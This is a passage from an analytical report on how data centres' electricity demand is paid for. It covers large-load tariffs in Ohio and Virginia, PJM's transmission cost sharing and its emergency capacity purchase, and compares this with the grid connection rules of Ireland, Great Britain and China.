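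A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee. Without the fee, a customer that left after five years of a 12-year contract with an 85% minimum would avoid about $530 million in payments. A fee equal to three years of minimum payments would recover about $230 million of that. A fee for the full amount would protect other customers better, but the utility could collect payment twice for the same capacity if a new customer soon took it over.

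These promises are worth little if the customer goes bankrupt, and developers often set up a separate company with few assets for each project. Utilities therefore ask for a deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from the parent company. In the example, a deposit worth two years of minimum payments would be about $150 million and would cover the utility for only those two years.

Regulators can also put data centres in a separate customer class. They normally divide a utility's costs among classes such as homes, shops and factories, then set prices for each class. If data centres share a class with factories, factories can end up paying for equipment that only data centres needed. A separate class makes the cost of serving data centres visible, but regulators still have to decide which costs to assign to it.

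Even with these terms, a data centre may not pay the full cost of the new equipment built to serve it, because most tariffs base prices on the utility's average costs. Minimum payments protect other customers if the expected demand doesn't arrive, but protecting them from expensive construction requires a higher price or an upfront contribution.

### The tariffs in Ohio and Virginia

Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025, and Virginia's approved one for Dominion that November:

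| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centres above 25 MW | Customers of at least 25 MW with a load factor above 75% |
| Minimum payment | 85% of reserved capacity | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years, including a ramp-up of four years | 14 years |
| Start | 2025 | January 2027 |

AEP Ohio also charges an exit fee and requires proof that the customer can pay. Its customers buy their electricity from competing suppliers, so the tariff protects other customers from the cost of unused wires but not from higher capacity prices in PJM's auctions.

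Dominion owns power plants, so its tariff covers generation too. The lower minimum for generation is defensible because Dominion can sell a plant's unused output in PJM's markets, but it can't sell the use of a substation that serves one empty site. If the $1 billion in the example paid for a power plant, Dominion would still have to recover $36 million a year from those sales or from other customers under the 60% minimum.

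After the Ohio tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that data-centre requests had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This drop is the best evidence that requiring financial commitments removes speculative projects, and Exelon's experience with signed transmission agreements also supports that conclusion. But the figures don't show how much of the 17 GW drop was speculative. Some developers may have moved to another state or decided to generate their own power. Some of the requests were also old, because AEP Ohio had frozen new data-centre agreements in central Ohio in 2023.

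Dominion's tariff has not started, so it does not provide a similar test. New requests were still arriving quickly in June 2026, after the tariff was approved.

In 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections while ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, audits hundreds of proposals, with a report due on 10 December, according to Utility Dive (2026). Connection requests to ERCOT had reached about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand. Unlike a tariff, which continues to discourage duplicate requests, an audit can remove only those already made.

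### Who pays for transmission lines

A large-load tariff covers one utility's charges, but a new transmission line can serve customers in several states. Climate Solutions Law explains that how PJM divides a line's cost among utility areas depends on the type of line. For the largest lines, PJM allocates half the cost according to each area's share of peak demand and half according to how much each area uses the line in a computer model of the grid. For most smaller lines, it allocates the whole cost according to modelled use.

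Suppose an area full of data centres accounts for 15% of PJM's peak demand and 60% of the use of a new $1 billion line. The area pays the average of those two shares, 37.5%, or $375 million, and customers elsewhere pay the other $625 million. Supporters of sharing the cost argue that large lines make the whole grid more reliable and will outlast the forecast used to justify them. Opponents argue that PJM might not have needed the line without the data centres.

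SPP, on the Great Plains, spreads the cost of its highest-voltage lines across the whole region and charges most of the cost of lower-voltage lines to the local area. Texas has traditionally divided transmission costs across the state according to demand at the monthly peak in each of four summer months. A data centre that cuts its demand at those four peaks can avoid much of the charge, even if it uses the lines heavily for the rest of the year.

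Inside a PJM utility area, customers generally pay for transmission according to their share of the local peak. If a new 500 MW campus brings an area's peak to 10,000 MW, the campus pays 5% of the area's transmission costs. The same split applies even to equipment that serves only the campus, if the utility includes it in its general transmission charge. For a $100 million substation, the campus would then pay $5 million and other customers would pay $95 million.

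The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, estimated that data-centre connections approved in PJM's region in 2024 will add $4.4 billion to the costs that utilities spread over all customers. That averages about $66 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, excluding the utilities' returns, but the actual cost varies widely by area.

The $4.4 billion is the cost of construction that existing rules spread over all customers. It doesn't measure how much worse off other customers are, because the data centres also start paying for the existing grid. If the area in the example already spends $1 billion a year on transmission, the campus would pay about $50 million of that. A $100 million substation adds about $9 million a year, so other customers would save about $42 million a year. If the campus also requires $1 billion of new regional lines, and the area pays for all of them,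 other customers would pay about $43 million a year more than they would without the campus.

In July 2026 consumer advocates from five states complained to FERC that its June order on PJM's large-load rules did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC had asked grid operators for cost recovery agreements, under which large customers would commit to paying their share, and for searchable data on upgrade costs. The agreements would help if a customer left early, but they would do little about the advocates' complaint if a customer still paid only 5% of the cost of a substation built for it.

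### PJM's emergency purchase of capacity

The same dispute has delayed PJM's special purchase of generating capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's states called for an emergency auction in which data-centre developers would contract for new supply. According to Utility Dive, PJM's board proposed its own version, which would charge the costs to utilities and other electricity suppliers. In May PJM moved the purchase forward from 2027 to September 2026. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, said waiting would present "a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*).

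A proposal for a voluntary purchase, in which suppliers would sign up for the capacity they needed, won more than two-thirds of the weighted vote of PJM's members. PJM's board rejected it because nothing guaranteed that the members would buy enough to cover the shortfall (Conboy, 2026, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*). PJM filed a compulsory plan with FERC on 31 July.

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) describes how the purchase would work:

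1. **Eligible supply.** Only new capacity can take part, including new agreements to cut demand. It must be running by June 2032.
2. **Selection.** PJM chooses the offers that can start earliest, then the cheapest among them. Individual offers can exceed $555 per MW-day, but the average can't.
3. **Payment.** Each plant receives the price it offered until mid-2043, for at most 15 years. Customers pay the difference between that price and PJM's normal auction price.
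4. **Delay.** A late plant pays a charge equal to 20% of its contract price for up to three years, after which PJM cancels the contract. Plants whose only problem is unfinished grid upgrades are exempt.

If a plant's offer is $600 per MW-day and the normal auction pays $325, customers pay the remaining $275. If the auction price later rises to $700, the plant returns $100, so the developer's income is predictable. With an average offer of $555 and an auction price of $325, customers would pay about $570 million a year extra for the original target of 6,831 MW.

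PJM also arranged for a consultant to match data centres with developers of new plants, so that it would have less to buy itself.

The most contested part was how to divide the cost. PJM planned to give each utility area a share based on its forecast load growth between 2026 and 2028, and to fix that share for 15 years. The utility could then assign its share to suppliers that serve data centres. If it didn't, everyone in the area would pay according to their share of peak demand.

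Suppose an area has to cover 1,000 MW at an additional cost of $230 per MW-day, and data centres make up a fifth of its peak. The additional cost is $84 million a year. Without a state rule that assigns this cost to the data centres, they pay $17 million and everyone else pays $67 million, even if the data centres caused all the growth. PJM has no authority over retail prices, so, as Conboy wrote, "state action will be essential". PJM told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

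### FERC's objections and the revised plan

On 29 September, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026) lists three matters that FERC set for a written hearing: the division of costs, the collateral that suppliers must post, and the obligations of a transmission owner that leaves PJM. FERC encouraged PJM to skip the hearing and file an improved plan. FERC's chairman called the situation a "mess", according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026).

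Suppliers originally had to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt assigned to them. At an additional cost of $230 per MW-day, their total payments over 15 years would be about $1.26 million per megawatt, less than the collateral. A lower auction price would make the payments larger, but a small supplier could still have struggled to raise the collateral.

PJM's revised plan, filed on 29 October, now bases each area's share on the growth in large loads from the actual summer peak in 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29. Utilities must report which of those loads are firm. These changes should keep customers in an area that has lost its speculative projects from paying for 15 years because of an old forecast. PJM also lowered the collateral, removed an exemption for some municipal utilities and cooperatives, and made suppliers responsible for their share even if they leave its region.

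Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, with results on 10 May. By then the purchase may be far smaller, because utilities have cut their forecasts. Howland reported that the consulting firm ICF concluded that these cuts reduce utilities' risks. Households still face a risk, because states have to make sure that suppliers pass the cost on to data centres.

### Should data centres bring their own generation?

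PJM's market monitor has proposed making data centres responsible for new supply before they affect the main capacity auction, according to BTW Media. Each new data centre would have to secure new generation through a 15-year contract, and a separate auction would buy capacity for those without one. If a project failed, unrelated customers would not pay for its capacity.

Most AI companies could afford this price. At $555 per MW-day, capacity for a data centre with a peak demand of 1,000 MW would cost $190 million a year, compared with $112 million at the latest auction price. The extra $78 million is less than 1% of the $8.5 billion a year that a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity costs its owner.

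A bigger problem is that power plants take longer to build than data centres. A strict rule would delay many projects, while a lenient one would let data centres draw on existing plants for years before their own supply was ready. A rule for new customers only might also be unfair, because they would pay more than existing customers for the same service. FERC rejected PJM's own version on 9 October, along with the plan to cut power to data centres that had not brought new capacity.

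The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to let large customers "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need and to protect households from subsidising them. It also cites the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative. Microsoft and the other companies that signed it have committed to paying for the generation and infrastructure they need, but regulators still have to calculate how much that is.

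States can go further because they control permits and retail prices. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, offered faster permits to data centres above 25 MW that use new power supplies from their own part of PJM's region and pay all the costs they cause. The share of their power that comes from reliable low-emission sources must rise from 10% in January 2027 to 32% in 2035. Developers who decline these terms must get every local permit before the state will consider their applications. The Data Center Coalition warned against changing the rules for projects already under way.

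In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO set up a separate company to supply its large customers. FERC approved the company's power sales to NIPSCO in November 2026. The arrangement is meant to keep households, which can't choose another utility, from paying for that supply.

### Disputes over contract terms

Data-centre companies generally accept that they should pay for their connections, but they dispute how utilities write the terms. Several opposed the Ohio tariff as discriminatory because it covers only data centres, not other customers of the same size. Ohio's regulator could reasonably treat data centres differently, since few other industries request hundreds of megawatts at several sites at once. The Virginia tariff avoids much of this objection by defining the customers it covers by size and load factor.

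Microsoft objects to the agreements for its Wisconsin campus, which the transmission company ATC and its affiliate Wisconsin Electric negotiated without Microsoft. According to Utility Dive, Microsoft told FERC that it could pay twice for the same facilities, that households could still bear some of the cost, and that the early-termination fee would give ATC an unjustified windfall.

Microsoft would benefit from a lower fee, but its objections could still be correct. As in the $1 billion example, a utility that collects the full remaining cost and also finds a new customer can be overpaid. The two utilities say the agreements will protect other customers. Wisconsin's regulator called the agreements an improvement on past practice but "far from fully responsive" to FERC's concerns, which gives Microsoft's criticism some independent support.

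In Illinois, the data-centre developer PowerHouse Hillwood accuses ComEd, Exelon's Chicago utility, of using its monopoly to block a project after the two disagreed about when a deposit was due. The developer wants FERC to require standard agreements, as it already does for power plants that connect to the grid. Standard terms would make it harder for a utility to favour one customer over another. They would also let regulators check one set of protections for households instead of a new contract for every campus.

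## How Ireland, Great Britain and China plan for data-centre demand

Most research on data centres and electricity prices covers the United States, so it is hard to tell which findings result from the demand itself and which from American rules. Duplicate requests for grid connections, for example, might arise because many US utilities take applications separately, or they might appear wherever a place in the queue costs little. Ireland and Great Britain each have one national grid operator and one energy regulator. In China, the state owns the grid and most of the large power plants.

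### Ireland: almost a quarter of national electricity

Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) bases its figures for data-centre electricity use on meter readings, which makes them more reliable than most national estimates. However, it has to identify which customers are data centres, partly by searching for the names of known operators.

| Year | Data centres | All other customers | Data centres' share |
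|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 GWh | 23,360 GWh | 5% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 24,493 GWh | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 24,242 GWh | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 25,324 GWh | 23% |

The energy regulator's *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) attributes 85% of the growth in demand from 2015 to 2023 to data centres. Extending the calculation to 2025 lowers the share to 77%, because other customers' demand has started to grow again.

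Ireland could connect so many data centres because its grid had spare capacity. According to the *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), high-voltage lines from the 1970s and 1980s let EirGrid, the national grid operator, sign contracts for over 2 GW without significant reinforcement, mostly around Dublin. Data centres drew an average of about 0.87 GW in 2025, or 44% of the contracted 2 GW. That is close to the 50% that ERCOT and Berkeley Lab assume for American sites, although the difference between contracted and actual demand in Ireland is partly due to contracted sites that have not connected yet.

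### The years when Dublin was closed

In November 2021, after warnings of rolling blackouts, Ireland's regulator told the grid companies to offer data centres a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the system. The public broadcaster RTÉ reported that the criteria included a site's location and its ability to cut demand when asked. The regulator opposed a formal ban, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the effect as a de facto moratorium. EirGrid stopped talks with most applicants and told the industry that it would sign no new agreements in the Dublin region until 2028 at the earliest, according to Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid*.

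Data centres' consumption nevertheless rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, because sites with older contracts kept filling up. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, but the figures don't show how much of the slowdown the restrictions caused. A pause like the one in Texas could take as long as these restrictions to affect demand.

Irish forecasts have also been too high. The Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the regulator, cites an EirGrid forecast based on signed contracts that data centres will use 9.4 TWh in 2025 and 14.6 TWh in 2034, when they would make up 31% of national demand. The 2025 figure is 23% above what the statistics office measured. EirGrid and the statistics office may define data centres differently. If they don't, the most likely cause is that sites filled more slowly or ran less heavily than EirGrid assumed, since signed contracts should contain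 few duplicates.

### What a new Irish data centre must provide

The CRU replaced the 2021 rules on 12 December 2025. The new policy bases its requirements on the maximum power a site may take from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, 1 MVA is roughly 1 MW.

| Grid capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 to below 10 MVA | A generator on site that covers the full capacity | 80% of annual use |
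| 10 MVA or more | Separately metered plant or storage, on site or electrically close, that covers the full capacity and sells into the market | 80% of annual use |

As in PJM, each plant gets credit only for the output the system can rely on. If the market credits a gas turbine at 90% of its capacity, a 100 MW data centre needs 111 MW of turbines. The renewable electricity must come from new projects in Ireland that receive no state support, and the operator has six years after the site first receives power to cover 80% of its annual electricity use this way. At a load factor of 85%, the 100 MW site would need about 600 GWh of renewable electricity a year, the output of roughly 230 MW of wind turbines that average 30% of their capacity. Wind and solar farms also count, at their credited value, towards the generation requirement.

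The data centre can't start or expand until its power plant is ready. If the plant later fails and the operator has no credible plan to replace it immediately, EirGrid can reduce the site's capacity or disconnect it, according to its *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026). In return, a site that complies is exempt from the compulsory cuts that Irish grid companies can impose in an emergency.

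These plants can bid only for one-year contracts in Ireland's capacity market, whereas other new plants normally get ten-year contracts, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The data-centre developer therefore bears more of the risk of low capacity prices.

PJM's market monitor has asked for a similar rule. Ireland could adopt one because a single regulator oversees both the grid and retail supply, while FERC and the states split that authority in PJM's region.

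Ireland's generation requirement helps keep Dublin closed to new data centres. Each conventional generator adds to the current that flows during a fault, and in Dublin that current is already close to or above what the circuit breakers can safely interrupt. EirGrid considers the region "fully constrained" until it builds more 400-kilovolt lines. It sees room for 50 to 100 MW each around Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in total, while developers are interested in another 6 GW. An applicant can get a connection offer in 7.5 to 18 months, but EirGrid advises developers to assume that many substations can't take new connections until the mid-2030s.

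The policy may not survive a High Court challenge from three environmental groups, who object that it allows data centres to rely on fossil fuels. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reported the start of the case in November. EirGrid has warned applicants that they proceed at their own risk.

### The effect on Irish prices

The CRU's announcement of the policy includes no estimate of how data centres have affected electricity bills, and the available figures can be used to argue either that they raised bills or that they lowered them. If the grid would have cost the same without data centres, their purchases lowered its average cost per kilowatt-hour by up to 23%, though households probably gained less.

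But the same growth also used up spare generating capacity. Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in the European Union. This doesn't show that the growth raised prices, because a small island system that depends heavily on gas would be expensive anyway.

### Great Britain: 76 GW of requests

British connection requests are inflated in the same way as American ones. Contracted demand in the connection queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, and the regulator, Ofgem, attributed about 73 GW of it to data centres, according to *A price for holding power*, by the law firm Forsters. Britain's peak demand in 2025 was around 45 GW. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports, from Ofgem's figures, that only about 2 GW of data centres had a connection and that 40 projects of at least 500 MW each accounted for 31.4 GW of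 the requests.

*Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in December Ofgem counted 373 data-centre projects requesting 75.8 GW, of which 8.2 GW was due to connect by 2030. Campbell works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the build-out. If all 8.2 GW connected on time and drew half of its capacity, as Texan data centres have done, it would add about 4 GW to demand.

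The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, publishes several pathways for future demand each year in its *Future Energy Scenarios* instead of a single forecast. Like EPRI's scenarios, these pathways help with national planning, but a network company can't use them to work out which of the 373 projects will need a substation.

NESO has already reformed the queue for power plants and storage, cutting it from more than 700 GW to 283 GW by favouring projects that are both ready and needed. Most of the projects that lost a fixed date lost it because their developers declined a firm offer. Even favoured projects have been delayed. Ofgem reported that 210 of 340 projects with protected dates would have their date or connection point changed (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026, *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*).

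Data centres in Great Britain wait up to eight years for a grid connection and have so far had to show only that they were ready, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026), a notice from the industry group techUK. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed that developers should have to meet set milestones to keep their place in the queue. They would also have to provide security for a commitment fee of up to £712,500 per megawatt from the day they accept a connection offer until they are ready to connect. A developer who drops out would lose the fee, according to Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms*.

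For a 500 MW campus, the maximum fee is £356 million, more than a thousand times what SPP charges to study a campus of that size. A developer could hardly afford to hold several places at that price. The fee would favour the largest companies, which can raise such guarantees easily, over smaller developers with equally sound projects. Ofgem intended to decide later in 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Demand Connections Reform*.

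### AI Growth Zones and location discounts

The British government also wants to choose where some data centres go. It designates AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers help with planning permission and grid access. In March 2026 it consulted on giving strategic projects priority in the queue for grid connections, according to A&O Shearman's *Connecting data centres to the power grid*.

Great Britain has one wholesale electricity price, and in July 2025 the government decided against regional prices. A data centre beside Scottish wind farms therefore pays the same wholesale price as one near London, even when the lines between them are full. At those times NESO pays wind farms in Scotland to produce less and gas plants in the south to produce more.

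In November 2025 the government announced that data centres in the zones would get discounts of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England, with a planned start in April 2027. A 500 MW campus in Scotland with a load factor of 85% would save about £89 million a year. The justification is that such a campus uses wind power that NESO would otherwise pay to switch off. This applies on windy days, but on calm days the campus adds to demand like any other customer. If the discount exceeds what the system saves, someone else has to pay the difference.

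### China: building before the demand arrives

China's National Energy Administration reported 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, about 540 GW more than a year earlier. About 315 GW of the increase was solar, which produces an average of about 40 GW at a typical 13% of rated capacity. The IEA estimates that Chinese data centres used around 100 TWh in 2024, an average of 11 to 12 GW and about 1% of the country's electricity.

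Data centres are a small part of the electricity demand that Chinese planners have to meet. National consumption grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, slightly more than all the world's data centres used. China built its power capacity mainly for factories, cooling and electric vehicles, and AI companies benefit from it.

Since 2022 China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered data centres towards eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where power is cheaper than on the coast. Distance from the coast matters little for training but can slow services that need an instant response. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many new centres used only 20–30% of their computing capacity and that the state planning agency was reviewing the sector.

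That range is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because Berkeley Lab expects American inference servers to reach only 20% utilisation by 2030. Outsiders also can't check the range, because the government publishes national totals for power plants and electricity use but no meter readings or utilisation rates for individual data centres.

Chinese businesses, including data centres, buy electricity at market-based prices within official limits, while households pay regulated prices. Coal power can cost up to 20% more or less than a provincial benchmark, and energy-intensive industries can pay more. Since 2024, businesses have also paid to keep coal plants available. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting some data centres' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Those centres' bills may therefore reflect local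 subsidies more than the cost of supplying their electricity.

### The four systems compared

| | PJM | Ireland | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | Utilities, then PJM | EirGrid | NESO | Central and provincial planners |
| Who builds ahead of demand | Utilities, mainly lines | EirGrid for lines; data centres for generation | Network companies, with Ofgem's approval | State-owned grid and power companies |
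| Who loses if demand fails to appear | Largely other customers, less deposits and minimum payments | Developers for power plants, other customers for shared lines | Largely other grid users; developers would bear more under the proposed fee | State-owned companies, local governments and business customers |
| Time for a large connection | About five years in the 500 MW example | Mid-2030s at many substations | Up to eight years | No comparable public figure |

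Speculative requests appeared in the British queue, under a single operator, once places were cheap and AI demand was rising. This is strong evidence that such requests don't depend on American rules. Technical problems also recur across countries. EirGrid reports that Irish data centres have suddenly cut their demand when the voltage fluctuated, and data centres in northern Virginia have also dropped off the grid without warning. The danger is greater in Ireland, where the whole island's peak demand is only about 7.5 GW.

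The jump in PJM's capacity prices depends much more on local rules. Ireland and Great Britain also hold capacity auctions, but new plants can get contracts of ten years in Ireland and up to 15 years in Great Britain, while PJM's auction guarantees a price for only one year. In China, regulated tariffs initially shield households from the cost of a shortage or surplus, so state companies and local governments bear the cost of a wrong forecast, and it is harder to trace in their accounts.
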